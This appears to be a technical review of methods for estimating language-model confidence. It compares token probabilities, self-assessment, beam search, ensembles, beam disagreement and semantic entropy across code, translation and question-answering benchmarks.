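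Token probabilities also rose as a summary went on. In Code Llama's summaries of Java code, the median probability was above 0.9 after the first 20 tokens, so later tokens pulled up the average and hid low probabilities near the start. Using only the first few tokens significantly improved the scores for only some combinations of model, language and prompt. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning, scoring the beginning and end of each answer separately.

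### Asking the model about its own answer

Spiess and colleagues found that stated confidence was little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.60 for GPT-3.5 across five datasets. The probability that a model assigned to "True" worked better for whole functions than for single lines, but it failed on code summaries. Virk and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave "True" a probability above 0.9 for 94% of its summaries, although at most about a quarter were close enough to the developer's.

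Spiess and colleagues added five earlier line completions to the True-or-False question, each marked as having passed or failed its tests. The skill after rescaling stayed at zero with random examples, but rose to 0.15, about twice that of the token probabilities, when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the new prompt. Like rescaling, this method requires a store of earlier outputs with known results.

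Other research is more favourable to self-assessment. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) cites comparisons in which stated confidence often outperformed token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites one study that found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, and another that found it prone to overconfidence. The task may matter, because a model may be able to judge a short factual answer from memory, but checking a program requires working out what it does.

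According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents it as the user's. A self-check might therefore be more useful if the prompt presents the model's answer as someone else's, though a team would have to test this on its own task.

A model may also fail to give a number. Spiess and colleagues recorded 0.5 after repeated failures, while *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of models that correct their own code, treats the confidence as missing. Recording 0.5 puts these outputs in the middle of the ranking, so they would pass a low threshold.

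### Greedy decoding and beam search compared

Hashimoto and colleagues directly tested how the decoding method affects confidence scores. They used three preference-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2 Chat, Zephyr and a version of Llama 3 tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models answered 17,210 trivia questions, summarised 11,334 news articles in one sentence, translated 2,998 German sentences into English and solved the HumanEval problems. The researchers tried beam widths of 3, 5 and 7 and reported the best for each model and task.

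The table shows how the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how well a score ranks outputs by quality, changed from greedy decoding to beam search. Values are multiplied by 100, and a negative value means the score ranked outputs worse than chance. The first four rows use sequence log-probability as the confidence score, and the last uses mean token entropy.

| Task and quality measure | Llama 2 | Llama 3 RLHF | Zephyr |
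|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (ROUGE-L) | 63 → 64 | 21 → 23 | 65 → 53 |
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 14 → 14 | 15 → 38 | 12 → 10 |
| Translation (COMET) | 46 → 53 | 82 → 48 | 82 → 81 |
| HumanEval (tests passed) | −11 → −25 | −31 → −39 | −27 → −35 |
| HumanEval, by mean entropy | −13 → −28 | −31 → −41 | −35 → −31 |

Outside code, beam search had no consistent effect on PRR. In translation, Llama 3's PRR fell steeply, Zephyr's barely changed and Llama 2's rose. All three models used a beam of 3, so Llama 3's drop does not depend on an unusually wide beam. In summarisation, Llama 3's PRR more than doubled.

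On HumanEval, every PRR was negative, so programs with higher probabilities were wrong more often. Summing scores over tokens cannot fully explain this, because mean token entropy, which averages over tokens, also had a negative PRR.

These figures are uncertain because they come from only 164 problems. Their standard deviations range from about 4 to 9 points, so most of the differences between greedy decoding and beam search could be due to chance. The negative values are less likely to be due to chance, because all except Llama 2's results with greedy decoding are more than three standard deviations below zero.

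Still, the reversal does not occur in every model. On the same benchmark, the product of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.44 for the weaker CodeGen2. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested two newer models from the Qwen2.5 family. The PRR was −10 with greedy decoding and about zero with beam search for the 7-billion-parameter version, and 2 and 9, respectively, for the 14-billion-parameter version. The reversal may therefore occur mainly in older or less capable models, although four or five models are too few to establish this.

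### Outputs that run on

Llama 3's translation quality fell sharply along with its translation PRR. In the paper's tables of output quality and average scores, the translation and summarisation columns appear to be swapped for this model. With the labels corrected, its COMET score fell from 77 with greedy decoding to 52 with beam search. The average negative log-probability, which grows with every token, rose from 9 to 352, while mean token entropy fell from 0.36 to 0.27.

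Dividing the negative log-probability by the mean entropy gives a rough estimate of output length. The estimate is 25 tokens for greedy decoding, which is reasonable for one sentence, and about 1,300 for beam search. Beam search therefore seems to have returned a lot of text beyond the translation.

Length normalisation could explain this. Hashimoto and colleagues based their code on the Transformers library, which by default divides the summed log-probability by length, so a long run of predictable tokens can raise an output's score. Without that division, the search would prefer a short output at −9 to a long one at −352. Predictable tokens also lower the mean entropy, which makes a runaway output look confident. This may be why the translation PRR of mean entropy fell from 68 to 8, an even larger drop than for log-probability.

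Hashimoto and colleagues point to repetition as one cause of overconfidence. Contrastive search, which penalises tokens that resemble earlier ones, gave the best average PRR for Llama 3 and Zephyr, less than one point above greedy decoding. Their measure of repetition, the share of distinct words, does not explain the beam search results, because it was almost the same for Llama 3's outputs with both methods. However, they calculated it sentence by sentence, so it could miss a whole sentence that the model repeats many times.

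*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes beam search as prone to repetition and better suited to tasks with a predictable output length. The length of a translation is normally predictable, but a chat model may add explanations or keep generating text after the translation.

This collapse also occurred in a version of Llama 3 with only supervised fine-tuning, so preference tuning did not cause it. Beam search lowered that version's COMET score from 86 to 57 and the share of HumanEval problems it solved from 48% to 8%. A team that gets similar results should check the length penalty and the end markers before blaming the confidence score.

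### How preference tuning changes probabilities

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers with high predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that both methods greatly over-represent the majority's preferences. Suppose a share *q* of people prefer answer A to answer B. If training fully achieves its objective, the relative probabilities of the two answers become

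$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(A)}{P_{\text{after}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(A)}{P_{\text{before}}(B)} \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty and is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If 60% of people prefer A, the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds in favor of A become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which gives A 98% of the two answers' combined probability. Real training may stop well short of this, but the calculation shows how a mild preference can become near-certainty. The result is the same whether both answers are correct or both are wrong.

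*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO can keep pushing preferred answers towards overconfidence. DPO's training objective depends on how far the preferred answer's probability has moved from its starting value, compared with that of the rejected answer, and not on the absolute probability of either. The paper contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the output probabilities directly. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that instruction tuning and synthetic training data are the main causes of miscalibration, so preference tuning may not be solely responsible.

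Hashimoto and colleagues compared the supervised and RLHF versions of Llama 3. After RLHF, PRR fell on trivia questions but tended to rise in translation. Beam search improved PRR in fewer cases than before, which they attribute to overconfidence in poor outputs. If overconfidence were the main influence, they would have expected RLHF to make PRR worse overall, but they did not find this.

This result is compatible with the evidence of overconfidence, because PRR measures ranking, not calibration. Preference tuning might even improve the ranking of translations. If it makes the model favor one of two equally good wordings, the model no longer lowers the probability of a good translation by splitting probability between them.

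PRR improved in fewer cases with a DPO version than with the RLHF version. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that DPO concentrates probability on the most likely token when it makes rejected answers less likely, a side effect known as squeezing. But a different group released the DPO model, so other differences in training could also have contributed.

### Tests on newer models

Studies from 2026 still find that token probabilities have limited value for code. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 17 uncertainty measures on programs from four open code models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. The best measure for each model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, and no measure was consistently the best.

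In one example, a function has to compare every pair of numbers in a list. One program does so, while another compares only neighbouring numbers and fails the tests. Code Llama gave the two programs similar average token probabilities. Each line of the wrong program is ordinary code, and the mistake is in what the program as a whole computes.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of two of the models. Instruction tuning could raise a model's confidence in failing programs without consistently making its scores better at separating them from working ones. Accepting only the programs with the highest confidence did not reliably raise the share that worked, and sometimes lowered it. After rescaling, the scores were little better than assigning every program the same probability of working, equal to the pass rate.

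*Functional Entropy* reports better results for larger commercial models. It tested five of them on 1,055 Python problems from programming contests, using greedy decoding. The table gives the AUROC of three scores based on token probabilities.

| Model | Problems solved | Geometric mean | Lowest token probability | Highest token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 0.580 | 0.762 | 0.770 |
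| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.691 | 0.773 | 0.766 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 0.761 | 0.783 | 0.797 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.729 | 0.705 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 0.757 | 0.738 | 0.779 |

The geometric mean performed close to chance for the most accurate model, perhaps because a strong model's errors involve only a few tokens. The highest token entropy worked about equally well for all five models. Comparing the behaviour of several sampled programs worked better than any of these scores, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87.

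Models that write out their reasoning also require a choice of which tokens to score. The final answer can have a high probability even after faulty reasoning, but *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* notes that low-probability tokens in the earlier steps may still signal an error. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the difference in token probability between correct and incorrect reasoning grew with the model's stated confidence, with a correlation of 0.99. This shows that two signals from the same model agree, which is weaker evidence than a test of how well either one detects errors.

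In research on reasoning, "beam search" can also mean a different method. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a separate verifier scores each reasoning step and discards weak continuations, and an external reward model chooses the final answer. The scores in such a system come from the verifier and the reward model, so its results are little evidence about the beam scores in a translation model.

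### Access through commercial interfaces

Anyone who runs an open model can choose its decoding method and read all its token probabilities. Commercial services often give users less access. Hashimoto and colleagues note that users cannot freely change how proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Gemini decode. A user may therefore be able to get token probabilities for one answer but not run beam search.

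In 2024, Virk and colleagues could not get full next-token distributions from OpenAI or Together AI, a company that hosts open models. They could see the five most likely tokens for GPT-3.5 but had no such list for the other two models. In 2026, *Functional Entropy* obtained token probabilities for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. The probabilities of the chosen tokens are enough to compute all the basic scores except token entropy, which requires the full distribution and can only be approximated from a short list of alternatives.

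Neither study covers the leading commercial models of late 2026, and access to token probabilities can differ between models from the same company. A team that plans to use them should check the documentation for its exact model, including whether the probabilities cover any hidden reasoning. The loss of beam search may make little difference when scoring a single answer. In a small test by Hashimoto and colleagues, Llama 2's translation PRR was 46 with both greedy decoding and random sampling.

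## Using the whole beam instead of the top output

Suppose a model answers "Who wrote Hamlet?" with "Shakespeare" at a probability of 0.4, "William Shakespeare" at 0.4 and "Christopher Marlowe" at 0.1. For a question about an obscure play, its best answer also has a probability of 0.4, followed by five other names at 0.1 each. The top score is 0.4 both times, although the model gives Shakespeare a combined probability of 0.8 and is much less certain who wrote the obscure play. Dividing by the beam total doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both beams add up to 0.9 and the beam-normalised probability is 0.44 in each.

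The runners-up contain the missing information. Researchers have tried several ways to use it, and they disagree about whether it is worth the trouble.

### Adding up the candidates that share a field

Some outputs consist of separate fields, such as the date and destination in a travel request. Two candidates can then differ as a whole but agree on a field. *How Does Beam Search improve Span-Level Confidence Estimation in Generative Sequence Labeling?* scores each field *f* in the top output by adding the probabilities of all candidates in the beam *B* that contain it, then dividing by the beam total:

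$$c(f) = \frac{\sum_{y \in B,\; f \in y} P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y \in B} P(y \mid x)}$$

In one example, for the input "do you have listings of diners in the area", the model's top output labels "diners" as a cuisine and "in the area" as a location. The location is wrong because it should be just "area". The location field's token probabilities multiply to 0.87, which looks fairly safe, but only two of the five candidates contain this field, and together they have 0.63 of the beam's probability. The correct field, "diners", gets 0.93 because only one candidate leaves it out. These figures imply that the top candidate has a beam-normalised probability of about 0.56, so a single score for the whole output would have cast doubt on both fields.

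The paper tested the method with the encoder-decoder model mT5 and a beam of 5. The table shows the expected calibration error for labelled phrases, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset | Token probabilities of the field | Share of the beam |
|---|---|---|
| Travel requests (ATIS) | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Virtual assistant requests (SNIPS) | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Voice assistant commands (mTOP) | 0.062 | 0.041 |
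| Restaurant searches (MIT-R) | 0.119 | 0.023 |
| Names in news text (CoNLL 2003) | 0.075 | 0.030 |
| Grammatical phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 0.026 | 0.020 |

Calibration improved on five of the six datasets, most on restaurant searches, where the model made the most errors. A milder method, which averages a field's own probability over the different beginnings in the beam, lowered the calibration error by at most 0.002.

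Widening the beam to ten candidates raised the error from 0.020 to 0.035 on travel requests and from 0.041 to 0.068 on voice commands. A short sentence may have only two or three sensible labellings, but a beam of ten has to return ten different ones, and the extra candidates probably pull down the scores of correct fields. The paper therefore uses fewer candidates for simpler outputs. It sets the number of candidates to the number of fields in the top output plus a constant chosen on validation data, with a minimum of two and a maximum of ten. This lowered the error to 0.016 on travel requests and 0.022 on voice commands.

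These results concern calibration only. The paper does not report whether the beam share ranks fields better, or whether Platt scaling of the token probabilities would have worked as well without a beam. It says beam search may require too much computation for billions of inputs, and recommends plain token probabilities in that case.

### A beam of two in product catalogues

Nikolakopoulos, Kaul and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, describe a model for Amazon's catalogue that reads a product's description and writes the value of an attribute, such as its material or whether a paper plate is dishwasher-safe. They used a beam of 2 to limit computation, and their confidence score is the top candidate's share of the two candidates' combined probability.

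The paper's formula for this share exponentiates the probabilities themselves, which would keep every score between 0.50 and 0.73. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues probably meant log-probabilities, which give the ordinary beam-normalised score.

Each combination of product type, attribute and country had its own threshold, which was the lowest at which at least 96% of the accepted values were correct and at least 30 values passed. SAGE met this standard for 95.8% of the combinations, with an average recall of 84.9%. Separate classifiers for each combination met it for 88.6%, with a recall of 70.4%.

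These figures are probably optimistic, because Nikolakopoulos and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. With 30 accepted values, a precision of 96% allows one error, and a system that is wrong 10% of the time would make at most one error in 30 about 18% of the time. The researchers also did not compare the beam score with any other confidence score, so the good results may come mainly from the model rather than the beam score.

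Part of the gain came from teaching the model to abstain. Its training data included two outputs for this, one for attributes that do not apply to a product and one for values that could not be worked out from the description. On a subset of 500 combinations, adding these outputs raised the share that met the standard from 84.4% to 94.2%, even though every product in that test had a value to find.

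SAGE can also write several values for one attribute, which could make a score for the whole output misleadingly low. If the top candidate is "cotton, polyester" and the runner-up is "polyester, cotton", the score may be close to 0.5 even though both list the same materials. Adding up the candidates' scores for each material would give both materials a score of 1.

### The shape of the distribution

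Free text has no fields to match. In *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) look only at how quickly the probabilities fall from the best candidate to the worst. They reason that a confident model separates the good outputs from the rest, whether there is one or several.

They propose two scores. The first is the ratio of the top candidate's probability to that of the *k*-th candidate, with *k* chosen on validation data. The second, which they call tail thinness, is the sum of the squared probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1:

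$$\text{tail thinness} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2$$

If one candidate has all the weight, the score is 1. Two equal candidates give 0.5, and a hundred give 0.01. With simple beam normalisation, the Hamlet question gets 0.41 and the obscure one 0.26, so this score distinguishes the two questions, while the top probability does not.

Flores and colleagues fine-tuned two small encoder-decoder models, BART and Flan-T5, and generated 100 candidates for each input. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the quality of the top output, measured by BLEU, word-level F1 or ROUGE-L.

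| Task | BART, mean token probability | BART, tail thinness | Flan-T5, mean token probability | Flan-T5, tail thinness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Filipino | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Translation, German | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Translation, Russian | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Questions, HotpotQA | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Questions, SQuAD | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
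| Summaries, debates | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Summaries, Reddit | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Summaries, CNN | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Summaries, XSum | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Tail thinness did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons, but the results were erratic. On German translation, it did far better than the mean token probability with BART but about half as well with Flan-T5. The paper reports correlations without their signs, so a score that ranked outputs backwards would look as good as one that ranked them correctly. The results for long summaries were weak, and Flores and colleagues suggest that even 100 candidates may be too few for such open-ended tasks.

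A more basic limitation is that the shape doesn't reflect what the candidates mean. Tail thinness would be the same if the two candidates at 0.4 were "1912" and "1913" instead of two forms of Shakespeare's name. Flores and colleagues also found Filipino translations that had high confidence scores even though Flan-T5 had failed to translate a few key terms, which changed the meaning of the sentence.

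### Several models instead of one

Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task, provides another kind of evidence. Malinin and Gales trained an ensemble of ten translation models for each language pair and an ensemble of six speech recognisers, varying only the models' random starting points within each one. They averaged the models' predictions to produce an output, then measured how much the models disagreed.

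Suppose the average probability of each of two words is 0.5. If every model gives both words 0.5, the input may simply allow two translations. If half the models are certain of one word and half are certain of the other, the average is the same, but the models have not learned a consistent answer. Malinin and Gales measure this disagreement over a beam as

$$\sum_{b} w_b \, \frac{1}{L_b} \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \frac{P(y_b \mid x)}{P_n(y_b \mid x)}$$

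where *P* is the ensemble's probability for candidate *b*, *Pₙ* is that of model *n*, *L*ᵦ is the candidate's length and *w*ᵦ is its weight in the beam. The result is zero if all the models agree.

Including the other candidates in the beam either made little difference to the detection of bad outputs or made it worse. The best detector in all five tests was the length-normalised log-probability of the top output, calculated with the ensemble. On English–German translation, its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) was 0.46, compared with 0.29 for the best measure of disagreement. An average over the beam reflects the model's overall uncertainty about the input, so it is less sensitive to the particular output the user will see.

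The whole beam was more useful for finding unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales gave the English–German models scrambled English, French and German, and tested whether the scores could separate these from normal English sentences. The table gives AUROCs, where a value below 0.5 means the scores tended to indicate more certainty for the unfamiliar input than for normal sentences.

| Input | Log-probability, top output | Log-probability, beam of 5 | Disagreement, top output | Disagreement, beam of 5 |
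|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled English | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| French | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| German | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

When the input was in the wrong language, the models copied it with high confidence, the same failure that wide beams produce in translation. Log-probability therefore wrongly suggested that these outputs were reliable, while disagreement over the beam still identified most of these inputs. Measuring that disagreement requires training and running ten models, and it worked less well when English–French models received German, with an AUROC of only 0.68.

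### Comparing each candidate with the answer

Fadeeva and colleagues keep the focus on the answer the user will see. They measure how strongly the other candidates disagree with it:

$$U(y_*) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \,\bigl(1 - s(y_i, y_*)\bigr)$$

Here *y*\* is the answer, *wᵢ* is the beam-normalised probability of candidate *i*, and *s* is a similarity between 0 and 1. A separate language model estimates *s* by predicting whether one text implies another.

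If the two forms of Shakespeare's name have a similarity of 1 and the names of different people have a similarity of 0, the disagreement is 0.11 for the Hamlet question and 0.56 for the obscure one. If the model had answered "Christopher Marlowe", the disagreement would have been 0.89, because the score depends on the answer as well as the question.

The usual way to estimate disagreement is to sample answers at random and count each equally. This wastes samples when answers are short. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples per trivia question from the model Gemma 3 4B, and for answers of two to four tokens, 30% to 50% of the samples were repeats. The score also changes between runs. A beam of ten candidates has no repeats and gives the same score every time, but it leaves out everything else the model might have written.

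### How much probability the beam must cover

Whether the beam or the samples give a better estimate depends on how much the beam leaves out. Let *m* be the beam mass, the share of the model's total probability that the *M* candidates cover. Let *d*₁ be the average disagreement inside the beam and *d*₂ the average outside it. The true disagreement is *m d*₁ + (1 − *m*)*d*₂, but the beam reveals only *d*₁, so its error is (1 − *m*)|*d*₁ − *d*₂|. Sampling is right on average, with a typical error of σ/√*M*, where σ is the standard deviation of the disagreement. The beam is therefore more accurate when

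$$(1-m)\,|d_1 - d_2| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Since disagreement lies between 0 and 1, the difference on the left is at most 1 and σ is at most ½. Fadeeva and colleagues substitute both maximums, which gives

$$m > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

For ten candidates, the beam mass would have to exceed 0.842. The paper presents this as a sufficient condition for any distribution, but substituting the maximum σ is a mistake. A smaller σ makes sampling more accurate, so a guarantee needs the lowest possible σ. Suppose the beam mass is 0.85, every candidate in the beam agrees with the answer and every other output disagrees. The beam's error is then 0.15, while σ is √(0.85 × 0.15) = 0.357, which gives sampling a typical error of 0.113 with ten samples. Sampling is more accurate in this case even though the beam mass exceeds 0.842.

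The argument can be repaired because the variance σ² is at least *m*(1 − *m*)(*d*₁ − *d*₂)², the contribution from the difference between the two groups. Substituting this lower bound for σ² gives *m* > *M*/(*M* + 1), or *m* > 0.909 for ten candidates.

With Gemma 3 4B, 22.7% of 2,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset met the 0.842 condition. For answers of up to three tokens, the share was between 30% and 40%. Fewer would meet the stricter condition. The beam can still be more accurate at a lower probability mass if the outputs it leaves out resemble those it contains. Neither condition is realistic for whole sentences. In Ott and colleagues' English–French experiment, even 10,000 sampled translations covered only about a quarter of the probability.

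### Results on short answers

A better estimate of disagreement may not detect errors better, so the experiments matter more than the condition. Fadeeva and colleagues tested six models, using greedy decoding for the answers, on six question-answering datasets. They computed the scores from 10 samples or a beam of 10. The last column multiplies the beam disagreement by the answer's negative log-probability. All values are average PRRs.

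| Model | Sequence probability | Disagreement, sampled | Disagreement, beam | Beam disagreement × log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.410 | 0.505 | 0.543 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.344 | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.426 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.471 | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 0.292 | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.345 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.376 | 0.477 | 0.478 | 0.473 |
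| Qwen 3 8B, instruct | 0.289 | 0.327 | 0.355 | 0.347 |

For the base version of Llama, about 70% of the improvement over sequence probability came from comparing answers at all, and the rest came from using the beam. The beam beat sampling for every model, though by only 0.001 for the base version of Qwen. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, disagreement was a worse signal of errors than sequence probability. The combined score is the safer choice because it beat sequence probability for all six models.

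The beam's advantage over sampling was clearest for very short answers and became negligible at about seven tokens or more. Longer samples repeat each other less often, so the beam has less duplication to avoid. The experiments capped answers at 20 tokens, so they provide little evidence about paragraphs or programs.

Most of the benefit came with only three to five candidates. A system that already uses beam search only has to compare them, while one that uses greedy decoding has to run an extra search. The exact weights seem less important. In a smaller test on TriviaQA, weighting all candidates equally raised Llama's PRR from 0.623 to 0.668, but on a dataset of conversational questions it lowered the PRR from 0.502 to 0.470.

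### Semantic entropy

A better-known method, semantic entropy, also groups answers by meaning. A language model decides which answers are equivalent, and the score is the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\log_2 P(c)$$

where *P*(*c*) is the total probability of the answers in group *c*. For the Hamlet beam, the entropy is 1.39 bits if each wording counts separately and 0.50 bits once the two forms of Shakespeare's name are in one group. The obscure question has 2.28 bits either way.

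Unlike disagreement, semantic entropy does not depend on which answer the model returns. For the Hamlet question, it would be 0.50 bits even if the model returned "Christopher Marlowe". Fadeeva and colleagues give this as the main reason it detected errors less well. With the base version of Gemma, its average PRR was 0.401 with samples and 0.472 with a beam, compared with 0.650 for beam disagreement. The improvement from 0.401 to 0.472 may not be due to the beam alone, because their sample formula weights every group equally, while their beam formula weights groups by probability.

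### The case for a single sequence

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that one output is enough to estimate a model's uncertainty. They start from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a set of predicted probabilities once the outcome is known. A model's uncertainty can then be defined as the expected penalty if its own probabilities are right.

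Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative log-probability of the outcome. The expected penalty is the entropy of all possible outputs, which researchers have to estimate from samples. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if the outcome is the most probable output and 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is then

$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

This requires only the probability of the best output. Finding that output exactly is infeasible, so Aichberger and colleagues use the sequence log-probability of the greedy output instead. The later paper *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* lists this log-probability as an efficient estimate that performs very well in practice.

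Aichberger and colleagues tested the single-sequence score on two trivia datasets and one of elementary mathematics problems, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.690 to 0.707 for three versions of semantic entropy that each needed ten samples. It did best in 13 of 18 settings. On TriviaQA, using the top output from beam search raised the AUROC slightly, but the researchers did not consider the gain worth the extra computation.

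These results conflict less with those of Fadeeva and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Across the six models Fadeeva and colleagues tested, the average PRR was 0.36 for sequence probability, 0.35 for semantic entropy and 0.45 for beam disagreement. The first two figures support the claim that one sequence can match semantic entropy. Aichberger and colleagues compared their score only with measures of entropy, which describe the input, and not with scores such as beam disagreement, which check the alternatives against the answer.

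The zero-one rule also treats a different wording as a miss, so it gives the Hamlet question an uncertainty of 0.6, the same as the obscure question. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores meaning. They describe a version that uses the total probability of the most likely meaning, which would be 0.8 for Shakespeare, but they leave it to future work. That version needs several outputs. For outputs made up of fields, adding up the probabilities of candidates that share a field value is a similar approach.

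Differences in wording should matter more in longer answers. When the models wrote full sentences instead of short phrases, and a language model judged both, the average AUROC of the single-sequence score fell from 0.72 to 0.62. But the best version of semantic entropy, which is designed to handle different wordings, reached only 0.61 on the full sentences, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

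Aichberger and colleagues also advise against length normalisation, since the zero-one rule requires the probability of the whole output. But Malinin and Gales found that removing normalisation lowered the PRR of their log-probability score from 0.47 to 0.31 on English–German translation and from 0.76 to 0.54 on difficult speech. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a trivia answer is right or wrong as a whole, whereas BLEU and word error rate measure how good an output is relative to its length.

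### When the whole beam agrees on a wrong answer

Agreement within a beam is weaker evidence than agreement among random samples, because beam search favours candidates that share a probable beginning. Suppose a model has to state the year of an event, and it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the wrong year, 1913, and 0.4 to the right one, 1912. It has three likely ways to finish the sentence after "1913", each with a probability of 0.3, and ten after "1912", each with a probability of 0.1.

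A beam of 3 keeps both years after the first step. At the next step, the three sentences with 1913 have a probability of 0.18 each, while those with 1912 have only 0.04 each. The final beam therefore contains three near-copies of the same wrong answer. Disagreement and semantic entropy are both 0, which indicates complete confidence, although the model gave the right year, 1912, a 40% chance. About four in ten random samples would include the right year.

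Fadeeva and colleagues tried to make the beam more varied with diverse beam search, which splits the candidates into groups and penalises a group for repeating what earlier groups have written. They tested eight settings with two models and two datasets, and it did not reliably improve on ordinary beam search. They also combined beam candidates with random samples from outside the beam, giving the samples the probability not covered by the beam. With five candidates of each kind, Llama's PRR on TriviaQA rose from 0.623 to 0.655, but its PRR on the conversational questions fell from 0.502 to 0.470.

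Sampling cannot help if the model has learned something false and gives it nearly all the probability. The samples and beam candidates then repeat the error, and an ensemble trained on the same data may too. Near-copies caused by the search are easier to suspect, because the beam mass, which is the sum of the candidates' raw probabilities, shows how much of the model's probability the beam covers. In the example with the two years, the mass is only 0.54, so the beam leaves out nearly half of the probability.
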